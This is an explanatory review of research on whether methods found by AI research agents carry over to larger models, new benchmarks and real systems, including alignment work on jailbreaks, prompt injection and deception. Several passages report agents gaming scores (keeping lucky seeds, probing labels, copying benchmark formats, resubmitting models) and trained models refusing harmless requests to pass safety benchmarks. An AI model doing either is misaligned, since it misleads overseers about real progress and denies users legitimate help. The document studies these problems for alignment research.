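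In nanochat, the best batch size also depends on the size of the model. Batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. According to the leaderboard notes on Mintlify, the original batch of about half a million tokens was tuned at 12 layers, and a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch helped cut training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours, although the new run also used about 3% less text. A search limited to 12 layers would have kept the smaller batch, because it worked better at that depth. The project now adjusts batch size to the model's depth automatically, and it accepts new leaderboard entries only if they work at several depths.

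In the same run, the CORE score rose from 0.2578 to 0.2602, but the loss got worse, from 0.7450 to 0.7465. The differences are small, CORE is noisy, and training on less text may account for the higher loss. Still, which run is better depends on the measure, so an agent can keep a change under one measure that it would reject under the other.

### Three settings that reversed

The University College Dublin study *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* tested settings one at a time. Its agent moved from a 5.8-million-parameter network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 to a 22-million-parameter network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Besides mixup, two other settings had the opposite effect after the move:

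- **Label smoothing** trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label.
- **Drop-path** randomly skips parts of the network during training.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network gained or lost from using each setting.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 |
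| Drop-path | −0.46 | +0.60 |

Mixup, label smoothing and drop-path are all forms of regularization, which makes it harder for a network to memorize its training examples. All three hurt the small network and helped the larger one, so their effects may have reversed for the same reason. The larger network can memorize more, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The study attributes the reversals of mixup and label smoothing to the number of classes, and that of drop-path to the size of the network. Since the network size and the dataset changed together, separating these explanations would take further runs, such as training the small network on CIFAR-100 and the larger one on CIFAR-10.

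The evidence for label smoothing is weak. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.13 points is a difference of 13 images. The agent normally ran each experiment once, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. The study also notes that its training and evaluation procedures changed between phases, which may explain some of the reversals.

The agent reused its old settings on the new problem, even though they might no longer suit it, and retuned them only after the researchers told it to. Other findings did transfer. For example, a deeper network beat a wider one with the same number of parameters on both datasets.

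### Does the ranking of data recipes stay the same?

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a small model can be used to choose training data for a larger one. Its system, AutoSelection, starts with 90,000 examples of instructions and answers and searches for a recipe, a sequence of steps such as filtering the examples, removing near-duplicates and drawing a random sample. It scores a recipe by fine-tuning a language model on the selected examples and averaging the model's results on four benchmarks.

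After searching with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers used the data from seven recipes to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rank at 1.5 billion | Score at 1.5 billion | Score at 7 billion | Rank at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.23 | 51.90 | 2 |
| 2 | 41.96 | 51.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 39.06 | 49.22 | 5 |
| 4 | 36.29 | 51.76 | 3 |
| 5 | 34.79 | 50.33 | 4 |
| 6 | 25.90 | 39.47 | 7 |
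| 7 | 25.74 | 44.54 | 6 |

The recipes' rankings on the small and larger models have a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. On the larger model, the recipe that did best on the small model scored only 0.02 points below the top recipe. That gap is far smaller than the variation of about half a point that the researchers found when they repeated one recipe with different random samples.

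The correlation depends partly on the two recipes that did very badly at both sizes, and it falls to 0.6 without them. The recipe that placed fourth on the small model was almost 6 points behind the winner there, but only 0.14 points behind on the large model. A funnel that kept the top three would have dropped it in favor of a recipe that turned out 2.5 points worse. The mistake would have done no harm in this case, because the funnel would also have kept the two best recipes.

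Wu and colleagues conclude that results from the small model are an approximate guide and that researchers still need to check them on the larger one. Their ranking leaves out a large model fine-tuned on all 90,000 examples, so it doesn't show whether the recipes still beat fine-tuning on the full set.

Their other experiments gave similar results. They compared eight simpler options, such as using all the data or keeping the examples most relevant to the benchmarks, on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The same four options did best at both sizes, but in a different order, so the small model's results were more useful for ruling out bad options than for choosing among good ones.

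### Screening designs before a full-scale test

*Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Population Evolution, a method that runs five searches at once on related datasets or training setups. When one search finds an improvement, the system trains new models with the same change in the other four. A change that helps in at least two of the four goes on to a larger test. Each search also receives the others' results, including the failures.

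The researchers compared this method with five independent searches, each of which sent its best designs straight to the larger test.

| Task | Population Evolution: passed / tested | Independent searches: passed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking items to recommend | 18 / 60 | 11 / 60 |
| Predicting how long people watch a video | 5 / 7 | 4 / 10 |
| Training a model to write code | 2 / 12 | 0 / 15 |

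Screening probably helped, although the shared results may also have led the searches to better designs. Even so, 42 of the 60 ranking designs failed the larger test after helping on at least two other datasets, which is a high failure rate for designs that had already transferred once.

Peng and colleagues followed three designs through every test. One ranking design improved results on all four other datasets and by 3.02% at the larger scale. Another raised performance by 10.66% on one of the other datasets but lowered it by 0.79% at the larger scale. A design for predicting watch time made results worse on one small dataset but reduced error by 2.17% at the larger scale. A stricter rule requiring improvement on every small dataset would have ruled out this design.

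Passing the larger test didn't always mean a gain was real. In the coding task, the searches used models with 1.5 billion parameters and the larger test used one with 3 billion. The best design improved the larger model's score by 6.64% on the 423 problems the researchers used to select designs. On 632 other problems, the larger model solved 23.10% with that design and 23.26% with the original method, a difference of about one problem. The earlier gain may have been a selection effect or specific to those 423 problems.

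The researchers also used Population Evolution to improve the training of a 185-million-parameter language model. The searches trained on 2% or 5% of the available text, and the best designs went on to full training only if they passed two tests with about 10% of it. For comparison, the researchers ran five parallel searches that used full training for every trial. With the same total computing time, each of these completed 14 rounds, while each search on the small samples completed 100.

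| Model | Method | Designs given full training | Successful designs | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Search on samples, then screen | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |
| Language model | Full training every time | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |
| Image-and-text model | Search on samples, then screen | 61 | 57 | 8.78% |
| Image-and-text model | Full training every time | 100 | 12 | 5.05% |

For the language model, a design succeeded if it raised average accuracy by at least 1% of its original value. The best design raised accuracy by about one percentage point, to 41.25%. It averaged the model's weights over roughly the last fifth of training, an idea already tried in another search on a 2% sample.

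Here the source environment was imperfect but allowed about seven times as many rounds, and searching in it led to better results in the target than searching in the target itself. The searches never used results from full training, so they could not adapt to them, but picking the best of 39 designs still makes that design's gain look somewhat too large. These stages differed in the amount of training text, so they are better evidence about short training runs standing in for long ones than about small models standing in for large ones.

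### Why some settings transfer

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to choose settings for a larger model. Researchers can find the best value at several sizes and extend the trend, or redefine the settings so that the best value stays about the same at every size. Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and co-authors developed, is a well-known example of the second approach. It adjusts the learning rate and the starting weights so that one training step changes each layer's output by a similar amount, however wide the layer is.

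Lion's first step shows why the learning rate has to change. Consider a unit that multiplies each of its n inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight and sums the results. Let δ be the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output.

1. The gradient for weight j is δxⱼ.
2. Lion changes that weight by −η sign(δxⱼ), where η is the learning rate.
3. On the same training example, the unit's output therefore changes by the sum of −η sign(δxⱼ)xⱼ over all the inputs. Each term equals −η sign(δ)|xⱼ|, so they all have the same sign and none of them cancel. The output changes by ηn times the average size of the inputs.

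With the same learning rate, a layer with 16 times as many inputs would change its output by 16 times as much. To keep the change constant, the learning rate must fall in proportion to the width:

η(n) = η(n₀) × n₀/n

Suppose a learning rate of 0.0004 works well at a width of 256 and the inputs have an average size of 1. One step then changes the output by 256 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.10. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by 1.64, which could make training unstable. The rule lowers the learning rate to 0.000025, which brings the change back to 0.10. The same rule applies to AdamW because its updates are also roughly the same size for every weight.

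The starting weights follow a different rule because they are random. Their contributions partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. Going from 256 to 4,096 inputs therefore requires starting weights a quarter as large, not a sixteenth. Neither rule applies to the first layer, because its number of inputs doesn't depend on the network's width.

This argument covers only changes in width, not changes in the number of layers, the batch size, the length of training or the dataset. Researchers could not have used it to predict that nanochat's deeper model needed a larger batch, or that mixup would help on CIFAR-100. Keeping the size of each step constant doesn't guarantee that the same learning rate is best at every width, so researchers still have to test that.

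### Small models need more tuning

Another reason settings often transfer, according to Lourie and colleagues, is that larger models are less sensitive to them. They trained language models with randomly chosen settings at sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have about a 28% chance of finding such a combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Reaching 73% at the smaller size would take about 16 tries.

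The number of settings that matter also falls with size. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of settings, γ, which drops towards one as models grow. After M random trials, the expected gap between the best loss found and the lowest achievable loss shrinks roughly as

M^(−2/γ)

If γ is 1, twice as many trials cut the gap to a quarter. If γ is 3, it takes eight times as many.

This can make comparisons between small models misleading. A new architecture tested with settings tuned for the old one may lose only because those settings don't suit it. A loop that tests one change at a time, as Karpathy's agent and the Dublin agent did, has this weakness. Some of the changes the loop keeps may also only correct poor settings, and such corrections should matter less on a larger model that is easier to tune. That could be one reason gains from small models shrink.

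Tuning also determines whether small models can predict the loss of larger ones. Researchers often use a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls with the number of parameters p and the amount of data d:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here ε is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other symbols, including η, which no longer means the learning rate, are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Lourie and colleagues estimated the law from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on larger ones. They found no usable pattern with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations the pattern was clear but its predictions were poor, and the predictions became accurate only with 256.

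Even a well-estimated law becomes unreliable far beyond the data, because ε is hard to estimate from small models. For example, the curves 1.8 + 1.2s^(−0.30) and 1.0 + 2.0s^(−0.157), where s is size relative to the smallest model, differ by at most about 0.02 between s = 1 and s = 8. At s = 1,000, the first predicts a loss of 1.95 and the second 1.68. If each curve described a different architecture, experiments on the small models could not reliably show which would have the lower loss at the larger size.

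Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on whether a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, should normalize its signals before or after each block of computation, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. They trained about 1,500 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. Normalizing before each block was easier to tune and gave better results across the sizes they tested, which agrees with current practice. But when they allowed each design its own value of ε, the fitted curves predicted that normalizing afterwards would eventually win. With a shared ε, normalizing before each block stayed ahead. They chose normalizing before each block because they gave more weight to the sizes they had tested than to the extrapolation. They already knew the accepted answer, so this was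 an easier test than predicting the outcome of an open question.

They limit their advice to changes in the model, with the training data held fixed. Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have had similar abilities, so loss is a good guide to which design is better. When the data changes, two models can have the same loss but different abilities. An experimenter searching for data recipes therefore has to measure performance on the tasks themselves, which Lourie and colleagues warn is much harder to predict from small models.

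## Do methods tuned on some benchmarks work on new tasks, models and data?

Methods that AI agents tuned on several benchmarks have usually kept at least part of their advantage on new ones, but when agents tuned on a single safety benchmark, almost none of the gain carried over to others. Transfer also depends on how much the new setting differs from the original. New examples of the same task rarely change which method is best, but a new task or a production system may lack something the method relied on. Some new settings have no reliable score, so nobody can check directly whether a method worked there.

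### New examples of the same task

In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve programs that predict ten properties of materials, such as the stiffness of a crystal. The agents made 701 attempts across seven separate searches. As in the study of drug properties, the agents could change only one part of the program in each search (here the features, the model, the numerical encoding of the chemical elements or the training data), and the researchers tested the winning programs, without further changes, on new examples. During the search, the agents saw the average score over five splits of the training data.

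On nine of the ten properties, the program that scored best during the search was also the best on the new examples. Matching programs to properties at random would get about 2.3 right. Of the 75 pairs of programs that didn't tie, 67 (89.3%) kept their order. The exception among the ten properties was the energy needed to peel a layer off a crystal, where the chosen program's error was 2.3% larger than the baseline's. That property had the smallest test set of the crystal tasks, with 128 examples.

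One average gain did reverse. A new encoding of the elements improved results by 1.4% during the search but worsened them by 3.0% on the new examples, averaged over the six properties where the programs could use the crystal's structure. Most of the loss came from the two smallest datasets.

These rankings were probably easy to preserve, because the final comparison for each property involved only four or five programs, and some performed very differently. For example, new features cut the error on one property by 47.9%. The new examples also came from the same datasets as the old ones, so the study is a better test of luck and overfitting than of a change in environment.

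Ning and colleagues then combined the best features with the best model for the six crystal properties. The combination reduced error by 26.3% on average, compared with 19.0% for the best single change on each property. They did no further tuning, but they got the idea for the combination from the held-out results, so the held-out examples were no longer a fully independent test of it.

### A different kind of data

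In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) adapted Karpathy's loop to English text, protein sequences, and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. The study consisted of 3,106 training runs, nearly all five minutes long, on models with about 8.6 million parameters.

Wijaya first checked whether five minutes of training predicts the results of two hours. For 20 randomly chosen architectures trained on molecules, the five-minute and two-hour rankings had a correlation of 0.54. If the scores follow bell curves, two architectures picked at random would keep their order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 20 architectures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Wijaya concludes that short runs can identify large improvements but not rank similar designs. The check did not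 cover text or proteins.

The agents found 41 changes to the architecture, and Wijaya reports that all 41 transferred across the three kinds of data. A change counted as transferring if it worsened the loss by less than 1%. This threshold is lenient because the searches had improved the loss by only about 2% on text and molecules, and by much less on proteins.

| Data | Average gain from the full search | 1% tolerance as a share of that gain |
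|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.6% | 38% |
| Molecules | 1.7% | 58% |
| Proteins | 0.25% | 405% |

On proteins, a change could therefore lower performance by four times the whole gain from a search and still pass. A change that did nothing would pass on any of the three. The result shows that the changes did little harm elsewhere, but not that they helped. Wijaya also reports a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, but it only rules out the prediction that 35% of the changes would pass this lenient test.

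Swapping whole architectures between domains gives better evidence. On text, the architecture found on molecules did 0.02% better than the one found on text, and the architecture found on proteins did 0.80% worse. Tuning only settings such as the learning rate left the loss on text about 2% higher than the full search did, so both transferred architectures seem to have kept most of the benefit of changing the architecture. There was less benefit to transfer to molecules, where tuning the settings alone worked better than the full search.

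The agents had found recognizably different architectures for the three kinds of data. Since these were nearly interchangeable, Wijaya suggests that the differences came from the order in which the agents tried things, not from what each kind of data requires. Nobody has tested whether this holds for larger models.

### From chat preferences to math, code and production

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

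PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after training with the teacher's help, and C is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, then PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher's accuracy has a PGR of 0.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic presented the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) as relevant to whether language models could help align themselves. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

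The 0.97 is a source score. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so the selection effect may have inflated it. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model. Others changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, judging whether solutions to math and coding problems are correct. They allowed themselves to retune a method's settings but not to add or remove parts. The idea with the highest PGR on chat preferences worked on both tasks. The other worked on math but failed on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code than for math.

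The agents' search had not included math and code, because they kept finding ways to get the answers without solving the problem. On math, they noticed that the most common answer to a question is often correct. On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which groups tended to be right, or ran the programs. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the held-out test sets, which contained different or harder problems. The scores carried over to new data but did not measure how well a strong model learns from a weak one, which is a failure of construct validity.

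The researchers also tried one of the agents' best ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, in Anthropic's production training system. They used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise.

Their explanation depends on how the method works. The method treats the teacher's label as evidence that may be wrong and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the strong model's own initial preference. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and labels reply A as better.

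- If the strong model initially gives B a 90% chance of being better, the probability that A is better falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%. The method changes the label to B.
- If the strong model gives B only a 55% chance, A still has a probability of about 66%, so A remains the more likely label.

On the production data, the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and don't regard the result as a fundamental limit. They had only asked it to choose between A and B with a single token, and had not tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the full replies.

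One unsuccessful trial cannot show that the agents' ideas generally fail in production. But the problem resembles the failure on code, where the strong model's initial judgments were also too poor for the method to use. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were found on, and work elsewhere only if those features are also present.

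### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a broader set of tests. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, one at a time, in language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data the model is processing).

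For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, each of which could use one processor for about 30 minutes. They saw the results on three to five benchmarks but none of the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

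If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, it closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent cannot score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

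An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They also scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that people had worked on. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

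Chen and colleagues first tested transfer on hidden benchmarks, one for each failure, that the agents had never seen. Some were close to the originals, such as new games from the same collection for power seeking. Others differed more, such as the one for prompt injection, which had the model act as an agent using software tools. The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

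The researchers next used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, while a judge model rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. For each failure, they tested whichever of the leading methods had the best result on the hidden benchmark. They did not use Petri scores to choose the methods, so the audit was a held-out test. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

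They also applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted on the hidden benchmarks and in the audits. In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different family. This may be because 74% of all the methods the agents proposed drew on the target model's own answers for training data. Repeating such a method on another model produces new training data suited to that model.

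All these comparisons are with the untrained model, so they meet the easiest standard of transfer, which is beating the baseline. Scores for following instructions also fell after training with all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, math or following instructions, but Chen and colleagues note in the earlier version that this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

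### What happens when agents tune on one benchmark?

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a search for prompt injection using only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on the first and hardly changing it on the second. The three figures average about 20%, but the score would be zero under the study's usual rule.

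A repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team shown the score from a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods and tested 453, of which 405 passed the checks on general ability and on refusing harmless requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

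The researchers then tested each team's winner on three measures, scored from 0 to 1, that its search had not used. For every team, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, with one measure rising and two falling. One of the three was the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, so the average combines two different abilities and may hide changes in opposite directions. Still, these results fall far short of the broad improvement that the scores on the teams' own benchmarks would suggest.

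In the main search for jailbreak defenses, by comparison, agents worked on the same small model but tuned on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, and their best method did improve results on StrongREJECT. A method that only helps a model recognize one style of attack can do well on one benchmark but is less likely to do well on several. In the terms of the impossibility theorem, adding benchmarks changes the source environment so that a narrow fix and a broader one can get different scores.

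Testing on varied benchmarks cannot rule out every narrow fix, because all the benchmarks may share a weakness. The simplest way to do well on any test of harmful requests is to refuse more of everything. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check against refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% minimum. This problem was exposed by a test that included harmless requests, and would have been missed by any number of additional tests of harmful ones.

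Some agents also tried to make their training data resemble the benchmarks. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main searches, and ten of these copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten reached the top three on a leaderboard. The most common form of cheating was resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Do higher benchmark scores mean better audits?

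Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method. Lower Petri scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
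| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle-ranked method, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The bottom-ranked method made deception worse than it was without training, although it had improved every benchmark the agents tuned on.

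Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- The benchmarks may stop measuring anything relevant to the audit once a method does reasonably well on them.
- The best methods may already be close to the safest behavior that a small model can learn in 30 minutes of training.
- The benefit may keep growing, but more slowly as scores rise, so that it only looks flat.

Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. The selection effect could add to the pattern, since part of the top methods' lead may be luck. If the flattening is real, a researcher could choose among the top half of the methods by another criterion, such as how well the model still follows instructions, and lose little safety.

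The benchmarks and the audit can also rank two methods in opposite orders. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking but allowed the agents to train models using only ideas that a judge model rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner had a higher benchmark score than the original winner but did worse in the audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the new one was much safer in the audit.

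One response is to use the audit itself to guide the search. Chen and colleagues did this by giving twelve agents a week on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Refusal was again the main obstacle. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission overall reached 48.0 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 21.6.

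Chen and colleagues also had agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Searching directly on a production-grade model avoids the kind of transfer that failed with Sonnet 4. But the audit was now the source environment, so these scores cannot show whether the improvements would carry over to other tests or to real use. They also did not test whether any of the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

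### What if the target has no reliable score?

In all these studies, the researchers could measure the result in the target, even when the agents could not. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can't make such measurements in important parts of alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise.

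Their main example is estimating the probability that a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely test this by giving a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm, so researchers must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn about the system from these.

They must also combine evidence whose errors may be related. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times, but if the tests share an assumption that doesn't hold for some systems, all five could miss it 10% of the time. The overall conclusion could then be far too confident even if each test result is correct as reported.

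Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could make these errors harder to find, even if the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. And some future arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

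Other sciences have recovered from errors of judgment through repeated experiments. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But in alignment, the decisive observation might come only after someone deploys a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes the related argument that if alignment has few tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe, it may be harder to automate than research that makes AI systems more capable.

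Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about moving from problems that have a score to problems nobody can grade. They argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make this possible. Agents would first find a training method on tasks with known answers. Researchers could then use it to train a strong model on fuzzy tasks, with imperfect human judgments as the weak teacher. If the method worked, the model would become better at those tasks than the people who supervised it.

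The disagreement is about whether a method chosen on tasks with known answers still works on tasks without them. Nobody can calculate PGR without correct labels, because both S and C depend on them. Wen and colleagues had scores for code and for production, so they could tell that one idea had failed on code and another had gained almost nothing in production. On a fuzzy task, the student might learn its supervisors' mistakes, and there would be no score to show it.

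It also matters whether the teacher and the strong model make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the method corrected the teacher because the strong model disagreed with it. Suppose instead that a teacher who is right 70% of the time and a strong model with 90% confidence both favor the wrong answer. Bayes' rule then gives that answer a probability of about 95%. This calculation assumes that the two err independently, which is doubtful when people supervise a model that learned from human writing.

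Bowkis and colleagues do not think the problem is hopeless, and they see two main approaches. One is scalable oversight, which improves the feedback on hard tasks, for example by breaking them into parts that people can check. However, existing proposals have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. The other is to train automated researchers on tasks that people can supervise and rely on them to generalize to the rest. This requires predicting how they will generalize, because nobody can directly measure their performance on the hard tasks. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests studying a system's behavior and internal workings to understand how it will generalize from tasks that people can evaluate well to those they evaluate poorly.

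The two Anthropic studies are consistent with this analysis. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and note that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. But deciding whether an evaluation measures the right thing is itself a fuzzy task. When audit scores stopped improving above the middle of the leaderboard, the benchmark scores were not enough to tell whether the models were as safe as they could be or the benchmarks had stopped measuring safety.

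## Do designs found in simulation work in real systems?

Some designs found in simulation work in real systems. The clearest case is a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which Google deployed across its data centers. The success rate of such designs is much harder to estimate, because most published cases are successes.

Simulators of different kinds of systems leave out different things. A data center simulator can do the same arithmetic as a real data center, but it usually omits the rest of the system and its users. Robot simulators simplify friction and contact. Calculations of a material's stability leave out how fast it forms and often how its atoms mix.

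### A scheduling rule for Google's data centers

*AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes an automated experimenter of the same name that uses language models to rewrite a population of programs. Google used an early version to improve Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to its machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, so any idle processors it has are stranded. A better rule for assigning jobs strands less capacity.

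AlphaEvolve's rule calculates two fractions for each machine that has room for a job. One, c, is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and the other, m, is the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg chooses the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. The terms c and m favor machines with plenty of both resources. The invented example below shows the scores for a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

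| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| Y | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| Z | 2 | 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |

The rule selects X. Placing the job on Y would leave 2 processors and 56 GB of memory free, and later jobs might be unable to use much of that memory. The rule also ranks X above Z, even though the job would fill Z exactly. The paper describes the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may not suit other data centers.

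During the search, a simulator scored each rule on past records of jobs and machines. The developers then tested the winner on recent records that the search had not used. The winner also beat the existing rule on these records, so Google rolled it out to every data center. The risk was limited because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job.

After deploying the rule, Google found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which the paper says confirmed the simulator's results. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May 2026, gives no new figure for Borg. One of the newer uses it describes cut write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes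 to storage for each unit of data it receives.

The Borg result is strong evidence of transfer because the gain persisted across the whole target system, not just in a pilot. However, the paper does not give the gain the simulator predicted, so readers cannot check how close it was to the actual gain. A replay of past jobs also leaves out how people react to the change. For example, engineers may submit more jobs if jobs start sooner.

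The source and target were also unusually similar. They had the same kinds of machines and jobs, and whether a job fits on a machine can be calculated with arithmetic. The main difference was that the mix of jobs changes over time, which the test on recent records addressed.

### Gains that shrink inside a larger system

A design can work in the target environment and still make little difference to the outcome people care about. Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip. This kernel does the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models. The search timed each candidate on real chips, so it needed no simulator. The developers used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new kernel was 23% faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%.

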